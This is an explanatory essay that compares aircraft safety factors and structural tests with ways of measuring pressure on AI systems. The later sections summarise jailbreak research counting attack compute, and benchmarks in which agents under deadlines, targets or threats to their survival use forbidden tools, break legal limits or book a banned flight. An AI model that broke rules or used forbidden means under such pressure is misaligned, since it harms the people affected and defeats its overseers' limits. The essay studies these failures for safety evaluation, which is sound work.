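Lowering the factor of safety reduces structural weight by a smaller percentage than it reduces the factor. Zipay and colleagues use a formula from a study of aluminium aeroplanes built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight grows with the factor of safety to the power 0.604. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 multiplies the weight by (1.4/1.5)^0.604, a saving of about 4 percent. Lowering it to 1.25 saves about 10.5 percent. If the formula also holds for increases, raising the factor to 2.0 would add about 19 percent. Because the formula is based on old metal aeroplanes, these figures are only a rough guide for a modern carbon-fibre airliner.

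Zipay and colleagues would rather save weight by tightening manufacturing tolerances, removing needlessly severe load cases and using controls that reduce the load than by lowering the factor. They also warn that a lower factor shortens the structure's life, because the metal is under higher stress on every flight.

### How a full-scale static test works

Manufacturers test smaller pieces before they test a whole airframe. Engineers start with "coupons", small samples of material that they pull or crush to breaking point. They then test structural elements such as joints and stiffened panels, followed by larger assemblies. Matsumura, Haftka and Kim, in *Contribution of Building-Block Test to Discover Unexpected Failure Modes*, explain that the aim is to find any disagreement between calculation and reality as early as possible. An airframe that breaks too soon can delay a whole programme,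 whereas a panel is cheap to replace.

For the full-scale test, the manufacturer builds an airframe that will never fly. Engineers set it in a steel frame and attach hydraulic jacks to the wings, tail and fuselage through pads and beams, which spread the force much as the air would. They leave out most of the equipment and represent its weight with more jacks. Thousands of strain gauges across the structure measure how far the material stretches. In some tests the engineers also pressurise the cabin.

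Engineers choose a load case, such as a pull-up at a load factor of 2.5, and raise the load in steps. At each step they compare the measured strains with the predictions, and stop if they cannot explain a difference. They hold the load when it reaches the limit load, check that controls and doors still work, then remove the load and look for permanent deformation. They repeat this for the other critical load cases.

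The ultimate tests come later, because they may ruin the airframe. The engineers increase the force to ultimate load and hold it for the required 3 seconds. The manufacturer may stop there, or go on until something breaks. The rules do not require testing to failure, but it shows how much strength the airframe has beyond ultimate load, which is useful if the company later wants to sell a heavier version.

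A static test on one airframe can reveal a mistake in the design that hundreds of aeroplanes share, but not a bad weld on the 300th. It also does not show how the structure will age, so manufacturers test separately for fatigue and damage tolerance (the ability to carry the required loads with a part cracked or failed).

### Results from four airliners

Boeing tested the 777 to destruction in January 1995. The wingtips had bent about 24 feet (7.3 metres) upwards when the wings broke at 1.54 times limit load. This was less than 3 percent above the required 1.5, so the designers had put in almost no excess strength.

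The wing of the Airbus A380 fell short by about as much. In February 2006, it broke between the inner and outer engines at roughly 1.45 times limit load, about 3 percent below ultimate load. Airbus added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement and used its calculations, corrected with the test data, to show that the stronger wing would reach 1.5 times limit load. European and American authorities certified the aeroplane that December without a second test to destruction.

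The 787 had a more serious problem. In a test in the spring of 2009, layers of carbon fibre separated where the stiffeners of the upper wing skin end at the fuselage, well below ultimate load. Boeing postponed the first flight and installed new fittings at 34 places in the joint, on the test airframe and on aeroplanes it had already built. It repeated the test in November, and the 787 first flew in December. The test airframe carried ultimate load in March 2010, with its wings bent up by about 25 feet. The 787 began test flights before it had passed the ultimate-load test, but it had to pass before any airline could carry passengers in it.

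In September 2019, the fuselage of Boeing's 777X test airframe tore open behind the wing at about 1.48 times limit load, or 99 percent of ultimate load. Boeing said it did not expect a significant effect on the design. According to news reports at the time, Boeing was likely to reinforce the area and cover the last 1 percent by analysis.

Three of these four tests exposed a weakness that the calculations had missed. Because the four are well-known cases, they can't tell us how often static tests fail, but they illustrate how regulators can treat a near miss. An authority could accept analysis for the A380's last 3 percent because hundreds of measurements had confirmed most of Airbus's model, the failure was in a known place, and engineers could calculate how much strength the extra metal would add. If an AI system withstood 290 of a required 300 attacks, its developer would find it much harder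 to show that the repaired system would withstand all 300.

### Flights beyond limit load

Airliners very rarely exceed limit load. Zipay and colleagues list seven that broke up in the air after doing so between 1963 and 1991. Six had flown into storms or severe turbulence. The seventh, a Lauda Air 767 with 223 people aboard, crashed in Thailand after a thrust reverser, normally used to slow the aeroplane on the runway, opened in flight.

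One of the six was BOAC Flight 911, a Boeing 707 that broke up near Mount Fuji in March 1966, killing all 124 people aboard. According to the accident report, as quoted by Zipay and colleagues, the aircraft broke up because "abnormally severe turbulence" imposed a gust load "considerably in excess of the design limit". A US Navy jet searching the area for the wreck recorded load factors from +9 to −4. No practical multiple of a normal gust load would have protected an airliner from turbulence like that.

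Other aeroplanes have survived, including a TWA Boeing 727 that rolled out of control at 39,000 feet in April 1979 and fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds. The crew regained control and landed the badly damaged aeroplane in Detroit. Eight passengers were slightly hurt.

In February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, lost power in one engine over the Pacific after about ten hours in the air. The captain did not use the rudder to correct for the uneven thrust, and the aeroplane rolled over and dived some 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The load factor reached about 5. American accident investigators found the wings permanently bent upwards by 2 to 3 inches (5 to 8 centimetres) at the tips and large pieces of the horizontal tail missing. The crew landed in San Francisco, and everyone aboard survived.

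A load factor of 5 is twice the limit and well above the 3.75 at ultimate load. But load factors are relative to weight, and the 747 had burned off much of its fuel. If it weighed two-thirds of its maximum, the lift on it was the same as at a load factor of about 3.3 at maximum weight, which is below ultimate. This comparison is rough, because fuel in the wings also reduces their bending. The wings were permanently bent but still attached, which is roughly the damage the rule allows between limit and ultimate load. The loss of parts of the tail went beyond that, and a slightly different dive might have ended in a crash.

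American Airlines Flight 587 exceeded limit load in a different way. In November 2001, an Airbus A300 flew through the wake of another airliner shortly after taking off from New York. The first officer responded by pushing the rudder pedals hard from side to side several times. The vertical tail broke off, and 265 people died, five of them on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the load on the tail had reached about twice limit load, so the tail was stronger than the rules required. The board attributed the accident to the first officer's unnecessary and excessive pedal movements, and named the sensitivity of the rudder controls and the airline's training as contributing factors.

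The design rules had covered a single push on a pedal, followed by a return to neutral, but not a rapid series of reversals. In 2022 the FAA added a rule that makes manufacturers account for pedal reversals, rather than raising the factor of safety for tails. Multiplying the listed loads by a larger factor may or may not cover a kind of load that isn't listed.

### How much safety comes from the factor

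*Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes* (Acar, Kale and colleagues, 2006) estimates that the factor of 1.5 alone would give a probability of structural failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The actual probability for airliners is around 1 in 100 million per flight.

Their work divides uncertainty into errors and variability. An error is the same for every aeroplane of a given model, such as a wrong estimate of the stress in a joint. Variability is the difference between individual aeroplanes, such as a slightly thinner sheet or a rougher flight. A computer simulates many imaginary companies, each with its own random errors, and the many aeroplanes each company builds. A part fails if it needs more material to carry its load than it has.

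A rough calculation by hand, with figures from a later model by Acar, Haftka and colleagues (2009), in *Including the Effects of Future Tests in Aircraft Structural Design*, gives a similar range. Set limit load at 1 and the average strength of a part at 1.5. Suppose the load on the part averages 1, with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and its strength has a standard deviation of 8 percent, or 0.12. The gap between strength and load then averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

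√(0.10² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.156

The part fails if the gap shrinks to zero, which is 3.2 standard deviations below its average. If the gap follows a bell curve, the chance of this is about 1 in 1,500.

Errors in design and construction raise the chance of failure to about 1 in 90. The 2009 model allows errors of up to 10 percent in the calculated load, in the predicted strength of structural elements and in the predicted strength of the whole structure, plus small errors in construction. Together these errors have a standard deviation of about 10 percent of the strength, or 0.15, which raises the standard deviation of the gap to about 0.22.

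Using a conservative value for material strength adds to this margin. With 50 coupon tests and the same 8 percent variation, the B-basis value is about 13 percent below the average strength. Designers who use it make the part about 15 percent thicker, which raises its average strength from 1.5 to about 1.73 times limit load. In the hand calculation, this lowers the chance of failure to about 1 in 100,000 without errors, but only to about 1 in 700 with them. Once the obvious variation has its own margin, most of the remaining risk comes from mistakes shared by every aeroplane of the same model.

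The certification test counters these shared mistakes by rejecting designs that break too early. In the 2009 model, about 6.5 percent of designs failed the test. The probability of failure in service was 1.27 in 10,000 with the test and 2.31 in 10,000 without it. Some of that difference arose because the designs that passed were slightly thicker on average. When the researchers made the average thickness equal, leaving out the test still raised the probability of failure by about half.

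According to the 2006 estimate, the factor, the careful material values and the test together might bring the probability down to about 1 in 10 million. In *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, Acar, Kale and Haftka suggest that the rest may come from severe load specifications and from redundancy, which means that if one part fails, others can carry its load.

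The absolute figures may not be reliable, since the 2009 model gives a much higher probability than the 2006 one for what look like similar precautions. They also depend heavily on the assumptions. In *Effects of Structural Tests on Aircraft Safety*, a fuller version of the 2009 work, Acar, Haftka and Kim consider one small region of one part, ignore fatigue and redundancy, and assume that every aeroplane meets limit load during its life. They say this last assumption makes their estimates very conservative. It also makes the estimates hard to compare with accident records, which give failures per flight. If an aeroplane makes 75,000 flights and meets limit load on one of them, a probability of 1.27 in 10,000 works out at less than 2 in a billion per flight for that part. The risk for the whole aeroplane is higher because it has many parts, but some of the gap between the model and the records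 may come from the difference in units.

The ranking of the precautions is probably more reliable than the figures. In *Comparing Effectiveness of Measures That Improve Aircraft Structural Safety*, Acar, Kale and Haftka (2007) found that reducing errors improves safety more than certification testing, which improves it more than an additional load factor. Reducing variability was even more effective, as long as the design strength rose to match. Acar concluded in his dissertation, *Aircraft Structural Safety*, that certification testing "cannot compete with even a small reduction in errors". If AI systems are similar, a regulator might gain more from better estimates and tests than from raising the multiple from 1.5 to 2.

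However, better knowledge does not always make an aeroplane safer. In the 2009 model, raising the number of coupon tests from 30 to 80 increased the probability of failure from 1.02 to 1.44 in 10,000. The rules require a company that has tested few samples to assume a lower material strength in its design. A company that tests more may assume a higher strength, so it makes the part thinner to save weight.

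All of these models assume that designers know roughly how wrong they might be. Matsumura and colleagues drop that assumption. In their example, a designer calculates a stress of 80 and expects an error of at most 10 percent, but the true stress is 100 because the calculation left out some behaviour of the structure. The material breaks at 115 on average. The designer would estimate a 3 percent probability of failure, but the true probability is 25 percent. In their fuller simulation, ignoring such unexpected errors made the estimated risk too low by orders of magnitude. Tests at ultimate load compensated for much of this difference and were especially good at finding large errors.

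## Scales on which pressure on an AI system can be measured

Boeing's engineers measured load in units of force, so they could say that the 777's wing broke at 1.54 times limit load. A two-level standard for AI also needs a unit that allows multiples, because its upper level is a multiple of its lower one. Researchers have proposed units for attacks, for pressure from an agent's task and for distribution shift. Some of these units allow multiples within narrow limits, but none can be used to convert one kind of pressure into another.

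### Why a multiple needs a ratio scale

An ordinal scale only ranks things. On the Beaufort wind scale, force 8 is stronger than force 4, but not twice as strong. The wind blows at roughly 19 metres per second at force 8 and 7 at force 4, so it is nearly three times as fast. Speed in metres per second is a ratio scale, so doubling the number means doubling the speed of the wind.

Converting newtons to pounds of force multiplies every load by the same constant, so a load that was 1.5 times another still is. Ratios on an ordinal scale can change, because any new numbers that keep the order are as good as the old ones. A tester who labels five levels of pressure 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 could just as well have chosen 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which would make the middle level twice the one below it instead of 1.5 times.

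A measure of pressure must use a ratio scale, and it must also rise with the strain on the system. If a refund agent always answers the same message in the same way, a fraudster who sends it 300 times instead of 200 adds no pressure. The measure must also describe the pressure rather than the system under test, so that a regulator can set the same level for two different systems.

### Computing operations as a measure of attack

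Security engineers have long rated defences by their work factor, the amount of computing an attacker needs to break them. *Risk Under Pressure* applies this idea to language models by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses. A model with N parameters (the numbers it learned in training) needs about

2 × N × L

operations to process L tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. For 7 billion parameters and 250 tokens, this comes to 3.5 trillion operations.

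An attack proceeds in steps. At each step the attacker sends a prompt, the model answers, and a second model judges whether the answer is harmful. The attack ends when it succeeds or reaches its permitted number of steps, λ. The risk at λ is

R(λ) = trials that succeed within λ steps / all trials

and C(λ) is the average number of operations per trial up to that point. Plotting R against C as λ grows gives a risk-compute curve. The compute needed to reach a chosen risk τ is

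C@τ = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ τ

Suppose each step takes 4 trillion operations, and out of ten attacks, three succeed at step 1 and three more at step 2. After two steps the risk is 60 percent. Three attacks used 4 trillion operations each and the other seven used 8 trillion each. The average, 6.8 trillion operations, is the compute needed to reach 50 percent risk.

The researchers tested ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench (200 requests) and JailbreakBench (100). They allowed up to 10 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. They used three classes of attack. Template attacks put the request into ready-made wording and take the least compute. Iterative refinement takes more because a second model rewrites the request after each refusal. Gradient-based attacks need access to the model's internals and take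 the most compute, because every step runs the model more than a hundred times.

These are some of the results on HarmBench, in trillions of operations needed to reach 50 percent risk:

| Model | Gradient-based | Refinement | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
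| Tulu 3, 8 billion, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, after all training stages | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The largest Qwen2.5 model has a different breaking point for each of three kinds of attack. A test that uses 60 trillion operations reaches about 2.6 times the breaking point for template attacks, 1.5 times the one for refinement attacks, and only 0.15 times the one for gradient-based attacks. Extra safety training made Qwen3 harder to break with refinement and template attacks but easier to break with gradient-based ones.

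A multiple could still work for AI systems. A wing breaks at different loads in different manoeuvres, and manufacturers work out the loads for each one. An AI standard could likewise set a separate number of operations for each class of attack. A tester told to use "1.5 times as many operations" would then know how many to run.

It is less clear that 1.5 times the operations puts 1.5 times the strain on the model. Each attack step takes more operations on a larger model, so a larger model looks harder to break even if it fails at the same step. A gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, but the largest model was also 15 times the size. Adjusted for size, the increase was only about a third. The success rate of template attacks after ten steps fell only from 99 percent on the smallest model to 94 percent on the largest. A regulator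 who set the lower level in operations would therefore subject small models to many more steps of attack than large ones.

Extra operations sometimes add no pressure. The researchers prepared gradient-based attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 and used them on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which stood in for a model whose internals an attacker cannot see. The success rate rose over the first few steps, then levelled off at about 15 percent however many more operations the attacker used.

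A count of operations also needs rules for what to include. *Risk Under Pressure* gives formulas that include the judge's computation in the attack's total. At the text lengths the researchers give, one call to their 8-billion-parameter judge would take about 29 trillion operations, more than several of the table's totals for a whole attack. Those totals must therefore count the judge in some other way. How the judge is counted affects the ratios between attack classes, because it adds a similar number of operations to each step, however many the step itself takes.

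A skilled person may find a jailbreak in an afternoon of thought, using almost no computing. Measuring pressure in hours of work would capture that effort, and measuring it in money could cover both people and machines, but wages and computing prices differ between attackers and change from year to year. *Risk Under Pressure* also leaves out attackers who adapt to a particular defence, and counts every success equally, however harmful the answer. In the safety-trained Qwen3, the compute needed to reach 50 percent risk varied about fivefold between subjects, with harassment at the high end and cybercrime at the low end, a range that a single figure for the model hides. A standard would also need a much lower threshold than 50 percent, which the method allows.

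### Graded pressure on agents

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures operational pressure with written messages of increasing severity, since there is no attacker whose work a tester could count. Its agent works in a simulated workplace and has two tools that could complete its task. The instructions forbid one of them and state the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error that the agent cannot fix. The agent then receives up to 12 of the messages in order and has up to 12 turns to respond to each. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point.

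The benchmark varies pressure along six dimensions: time, money, scarce resources, offers of more power, threats to the agent's own survival, and hints that nobody is checking. Each dimension has five components, each with levels from 0 (no pressure) to 10 (catastrophe), but the benchmark uses only levels 1 to 9. Each message combines levels from all five components. The senders also become more important, from an automated system up to a board member.

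Across 12 models, the average score was 18.6 percent without pressure and 46.9 percent with it. OpenAI's o3 rose from 2.2 to 10.5 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 3.7 to 77.8 percent. Part of the rise could come from the extra turns, which give an agent more chances to fail. But for some models, more than 90 percent of forbidden calls came right after a new message, which suggests that the messages themselves had an effect.

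The researchers then gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, leaving its function and the warning against it unchanged. The average score rose to 64.2 percent. For OpenAI's o4-mini, pressure had raised the score by 8 points, from 7.8 to 15.8 percent, and the new name raised it by another 43.5 points. A tool's name is not one of the six dimensions, so a carefully graded scale of pressure can still omit the factor that most affects a particular model's score.

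The levels are ordinal, although many of them have numbers attached. The deadline is more than six months away at level 1 and less than an hour away at level 9, so the time left shrinks by a factor of over 4,000. The expected loss from a delay rises from under 5 percent to over 95 percent, a factor of about 19. The urgency of the task goes from "1.0x" to "50.0x", with no defined baseline. Multiplying level 6 by 1.5 gives level 9, but this has no fixed meaning in hours, losses or anything else. Sehwag and colleagues report that GPT-4o fails at an average level of 5.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.1, but these averages treat all the steps between levels as equal.

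Newer models do better in some cases, but the scales are no more precise. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, tested eight models as sales assistants in 32 situations where the most profitable product could harm the customer. Their instructions to the models had five levels, from neutral to stating that revenue is the only metric. At the highest level, Claude Opus 4.5 never failed badly, GPT-5.2 did so in 2 percent of cases, and the other six models did so in 17 to 41 percent.

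Petrova and Burden report that the highest level of pressure increased harmful compliance by 504 percent, as scored by another model from 1 to 10. If the starting point was the neutral level, where the average was 1.08, the score rose to about 6.5. If that model had scored the same answers from 0 to 9, the average would have risen from 0.08 to about 5.5, an increase of nearly 7,000 percent. The percentage therefore depends mostly on where the scale starts, since the tested models' behaviour would be identical in both cases.

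Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, come closest to a ratio scale for operational pressure. They test eight models, including three from 2026 (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5), on economic tasks with numerical targets. In one task, an agent manages a portfolio for 30 periods under a legal limit on how much of a single asset it may hold. Its target rises after the tenth period and again after the twentieth. A control agent keeps the original target throughout.

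All eight models stayed within the limit for the first ten periods. Once the target exceeded what a lawful portfolio could reach, the average violation rate jumped to 87.5 percent, and it was 84 percent after the next rise. The control agents never broke the limit, so the higher target was the cause. In a second task, agents set wages, and none broke the law until the target fell to 2,200 yuan a month, about 5 percent below the minimum wage of 2,320. Five of the eight models then set illegal wages. GPT-5.4 did not, although it had broken the portfolio limit in every period after the target first rose.

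A target in yuan or percentage returns has a true zero and equal units, but the effect of multiplying it depends on what the agent can lawfully achieve. Suppose the best lawful return is 10 percent. Multiplying the target by 1.5 changes very little if it goes from 4 to 6 percent, but makes the task impossible to do lawfully if it goes from 8 to 12 percent. The test then shows whether the agent will admit that it can't meet the target, instead of whether it can meet a demanding target within the rules. Dividing the target by the best lawful result would make this change visible, because the change always comes at a ratio of 1. The tester has to know the best lawful result, which is easier to work out in a simulation than in a real business.

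Ling and colleagues changed the target only twice, and they attribute the sudden jump to that schedule. Their data therefore do not show how the violation rate would grow if the target rose gradually. Anthropic (2026) did not need a scale of pressure for its simulations with still newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because it was looking for the kinds of misbehaviour that occur.

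### Pressure that builds up during a task

An agent can also come under pressure because its task is going badly, without receiving a message or a new target. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) calls this agentic pressure. It can come from a shrinking budget of time or money, from tools that keep failing, or from a user who grows more insistent. In one example, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning under a rule against flying. It searches the train routes, finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late, tries again, and then books a flight as an "exception". When the trip isn't urgent, the agent reaches the same dead end and explains that no permitted route exists.

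The main experiment measures safety under low and high pressure as the average share of rules the agent obeys at each step. Under high pressure, this share fell from 0.711 to 0.545 for GPT-4o and from 0.692 to 0.468 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 61 to 69 percent of episodes, so it seems to have been breaking rules to reach its goal rather than just getting confused. When GPT-4o was asked to check its own plan first, the share of rules obeyed fell slightly more, from 0.709 to 0.529. Keeping signs of pressure away from the part of the system that makes the plan reduced the fall for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.224 to 0.125.

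Two levels can show that pressure matters, but not how its effect grows. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, propose a formula:

pressure = σ( (work still required / capacity remaining) × urgency )

Capacity could be measured in steps, time or money. The function σ describes how sensitive a particular model is. If a task needs 10 more steps and the agent has 20 left, the ratio of work to capacity is 0.5. If the next 10 steps achieve nothing, the ratio rises to 1. After another 5 wasted steps it is 2, four times the starting value, though the tester has changed nothing. To apply a stated multiple, a tester would have to control how the whole task unfolds, or record the highest ratio the agent reached before it broke a rule.

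The ratio of work to capacity is a promising unit, because it has a true zero and a tester can count steps. The complete formula is less suitable for a standard because it combines work and capacity, which in aircraft terms belong to the load, with σ, which belongs to the strength of the structure. The same task therefore puts different "pressure" on different models, so a regulator could not set a common level. Urgency also has no unit. Jiang and colleagues call their equations conceptual and do not intend them for calculation. Their experiments again compare only low and high pressure, and their GPT-4o figures are the same as in the earlier paper, so those figures do not independently support the formula.

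### How far apart two sets of data are

Early work on distribution shift also used graded levels. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. Researchers can use the levels to compare image classifiers as conditions worsen. But the levels only rank severity within each kind of corruption, so level 3 fog is not necessarily as severe as level 3 blur, and neither is three times as severe as its level 1.

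Statisticians can instead measure the distance between two distributions, the one that produced the training data and the one a system meets in use. Every such distance is zero when the two are identical. One widely used measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) × ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

where P(x) is the share of case x in the training data and Q(x) its share in use. Suppose 10 percent of the patients in a hospital's training data were over 80, and the share in use rises to 20 percent. If nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.044. If the share rises to 30 percent, the divergence is about 0.154. By the change in share, the shift to 30 percent is twice as large as the shift to 20. By KL divergence, it is about 3.5 times as large.

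This disagreement would arise as soon as a regulator wrote a standard. If 20 percent of patients are over 80 at the lower test level, multiplying the change in share by 1.5 gives an upper level of 25 percent, while multiplying the divergence by 1.5 gives about 22.5 percent. Both calculations are correct, so the regulator has to specify which distance the multiple applies to.

KL divergence becomes infinite when a new scanner produces images that could never have occurred in the old data, as *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes, so a tester can't multiply it by 1.5 to set a larger shift. The Wasserstein distance can stay finite when new kinds of input appear, as *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) points out. It treats each distribution as a pile of sand and measures how far, on average, the sand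 has to move to turn one pile into the other. If a new scanner makes every image 10 units brighter, the distance is 10 units of brightness, and 1.5 times that shift is 15 units.

The Wasserstein distance also has gaps. According to *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024), it suits shifts that move the inputs but does not capture others, such as a change in how common each correct answer is. Using it on text also requires choosing how to measure the distance between two sentences. Counting changed letters would put "do" and "do not" close together. The choice matters because small changes of syntax, in the work that Levy and Perl cite, were enough to make models switch between refusing and complying.

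Once researchers have chosen a distance, they can treat every distribution within a radius ε of the training data as possible, and look for the model with the lowest error under the worst of them:

choose h to minimise the largest average error of h over all Q with distance(Q, P) ≤ ε

This is distributionally robust optimisation. *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses such a Wasserstein radius to measure the size of a deployment shift for models that learn to generate data by removing noise. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* gives accuracy guarantees for any shift within a certified radius. In theory, this is very close to the aircraft rule, because the lower test level would be ε and the upper level 1.5 × ε.

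The difficulty is choosing ε. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) calls a plausible choice one of the biggest challenges in such methods, and reverses the calculation. Instead of fixing a shift and measuring the damage, it fixes the damage and finds the smallest shift that causes it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives a version of the formula for prediction error:

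I(t) = the smallest D(Q‖P) for which the average error under Q is at least t

Finding the smallest shift in the mix of cases that makes a model's error rate unacceptable is the statistical equivalent of loading a wing until it breaks. Suppose an error rate of 10 percent is unacceptable. For a model that starts with 5 percent of cases wrong, the smallest shift that raises the rate to 10 percent has a divergence of about 0.021. For a model that starts with 2 percent wrong, the divergence is about 0.084, four times as large. Dividing the breaking shift by the largest expected shift would give a safety factor analogous to the 1.54 of the 777's wing.

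But when every answer is either right or wrong, I(t) depends only on t and the ordinary error rate. The formula assumes that the environment could supply more of exactly the cases the model gets wrong. Two models with 5 percent error rates therefore get the same score, even if one fails on random blurred images and the other on every image from one make of scanner. A hospital that might buy that scanner would want to tell them apart. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader criterion that covers both corrupted data and changes in the mix of groups. Combining the two in one score in effect means deciding how much blur is as bad as ten extra patients over 80.

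Varshney and Alemzadeh avoid measuring the size of the shift, and put the ratio on the harm instead. They write θ for whatever is unknown about the difference between training and use. R(h, θ) is the expected harm from model h when θ is true, and R*(θ) is the lowest harm that any model could have achieved by knowing θ in advance. The developer then limits or minimises one of these quantities:

safety factor: the largest value of R(h, θ) / R*(θ) over all θ

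safety margin: the largest value of R(h, θ) − R*(θ) over all θ

The ratio and the difference between a model's errors and those of the best possible model can give different answers about which conditions are worst. Suppose the best possible driving model would make 2 errors per 1,000 decisions in clear weather and 20 in fog, while the actual model makes 4 and 30. The ratio is higher in clear weather (2, against 1.5 in fog), but the difference is larger in fog (10 errors, against 2 in clear weather), so a developer who minimises the ratio would work on clear weather and one who minimises the difference would work on fog. Both formulas are meaningful if the harms have a sensible unit. But a ratio of 1.5 here means that the model does 50 percent more harm than necessary, whereas in the aircraft rule it means that the structure survives 50 percent more load than expected. A regulator could require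 both a limit on excess harm and a margin for extra load, but could not use compliance with the harm limit as evidence of the load margin.

For language-model agents, simple counts may be more practical than distances between texts. In a preliminary study, Jiang and Tang lengthened travel-planning tasks from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, and separately made the agents' tools return occasional errors and incomplete answers. In both cases the agents obeyed fewer of the rules. A tester could express either change as a ratio, such as 75 steps instead of 50, or faults in 15 percent of tool calls instead of 10. These numbers describe the agent's surroundings and do not depend on the model being tested, but they cover only a small part of what can change in use.

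### Whether one number can combine them

Engineers can compare a gust with a pull-up by the force each puts on an aircraft, but pressures on an AI system have no common unit. The closest substitute would be to rate each kind of pressure by its effect on a reference model. If an attack using 40 trillion operations and a certain impossible target each made the reference model fail half the time, they would count as equal. ImageNet-C does a limited version of this by dividing a model's errors on each type of image corruption by those of AlexNet, an older image classifier, before averaging.

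Different things are hard for different models, so the method does not work. In the tests by Ling and colleagues, GLM-5 had the lowest overall violation rate, at 8.5 percent, and the small Qwen2.5 model had the highest, at 40.6 percent. On privacy, however, GLM-5 had a higher rate than Qwen2.5, at 41.7 percent compared with 35.4 percent. A pressure rating based on one of these models would be wrong for the other.

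Even for a single model, the order of strength among kinds of pressure can change from one rule to another. GPT-5.4-mini broke the limit on holdings in 92 percent of cases when it had only a return to pursue, but never when a user asked it to. It paid less than the minimum wage in 96 percent of cases when a user asked it to, but never in pursuit of its own target. It is therefore impossible to say in general whether a user's request or a performance target is the greater pressure, let alone how many times greater.

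A standard could instead copy the flight envelope, which requires strength at every permitted combination of airspeed and load factor rather than adding the two together. Testers would state each pressure in its own unit, such as operations for one class of attack, the target divided by the best lawful result, or the share of faulty tool calls. Each pressure would have its own lower and upper level. The regulator would also have to specify which pressures to raise together. If Jiang and colleagues are right that urgency multiplies the effect of scarce resources, raising both by a factor of 1.5 produces 2.25 times the pressure. An agent could pass a separate test for each and still fail when both occur at once.

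## Estimating the worst pressure to expect in deployment

Even if each kind of pressure on an AI system has its own unit, a two-level standard still needs a number for the lower test level. Defining that level as "the worst pressure expected in deployment" does not provide one, because if enough people use a system for long enough, somebody will exceed almost any level a regulator might choose.

### What "worst expected" has to specify

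A regulator could define the lower test level for one kind of pressure as the value L for which

P(highest pressure during period T > L) = q

given a stated group of users and stated conditions of use. Here q is the accepted chance that the real pressure will exceed L at least once.

Suppose a shop's refund agent meets 1,000 fraudsters a year, who act independently, and 1 in 1,000 of them makes more than 200 attempts. The chance that at least one fraudster exceeds 200 attempts in a year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. Suppose also that the share of fraudsters who persist falls tenfold with every further 100 attempts. The lower test level then depends on the regulator's choices as follows:

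| Users and period | Accepted chance of exceeding the level | Lower test level (attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| One shop, one year | 63% | 200 |
| One shop, one year | 10% | about 300 |
| One shop, five years | 10% | about 370 |
| A thousand such shops, one year | 10% | about 600 |

Going from one shop to a thousand doubles the level, a bigger change than the factor of 1.5 between limit and ultimate load. Which users to count depends on the harm. A shop can absorb the loss of one refund, so it may be enough to consider each shop separately. If a single success anywhere could be a disaster, as with instructions for a weapon, the regulator has to count everyone who uses the model.

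The level also depends on how quickly fraudsters become rarer as the number of attempts increases. If their share falls tenfold each time the number of attempts doubles, the level at 10 percent is about 390 instead of 300 for one shop, and about 3,150 instead of 600 for a thousand shops. A shop that has seen only one or two people make more than 200 attempts can't tell from its records which pattern is right.

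In software engineering, an operational profile describes how people will use a system and how often each kind of use occurs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) bases its reliability estimates for image classifiers and similar components on such a profile, because the same software fails more or less often depending on what its users do. Its case studies include underwater and ground vehicles, which have a fairly narrow range of uses. For the lower test level, the most important part of the profile is the rare, extreme uses, which have the least data.

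### Forecasting the worst of many queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this extreme from a small sample. Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a deployed model may receive billions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in the test may still occur in use.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one query may produce 999 refusals and then a harmful answer. The elicitation probability of a query x is

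p(x) = P(an answer sampled from the model shows the specified behaviour)

Queries that produce no failures in a test can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion. The forecast uses this difference. A tester who records only one answer to each query would miss it, and the model would look perfectly safe.

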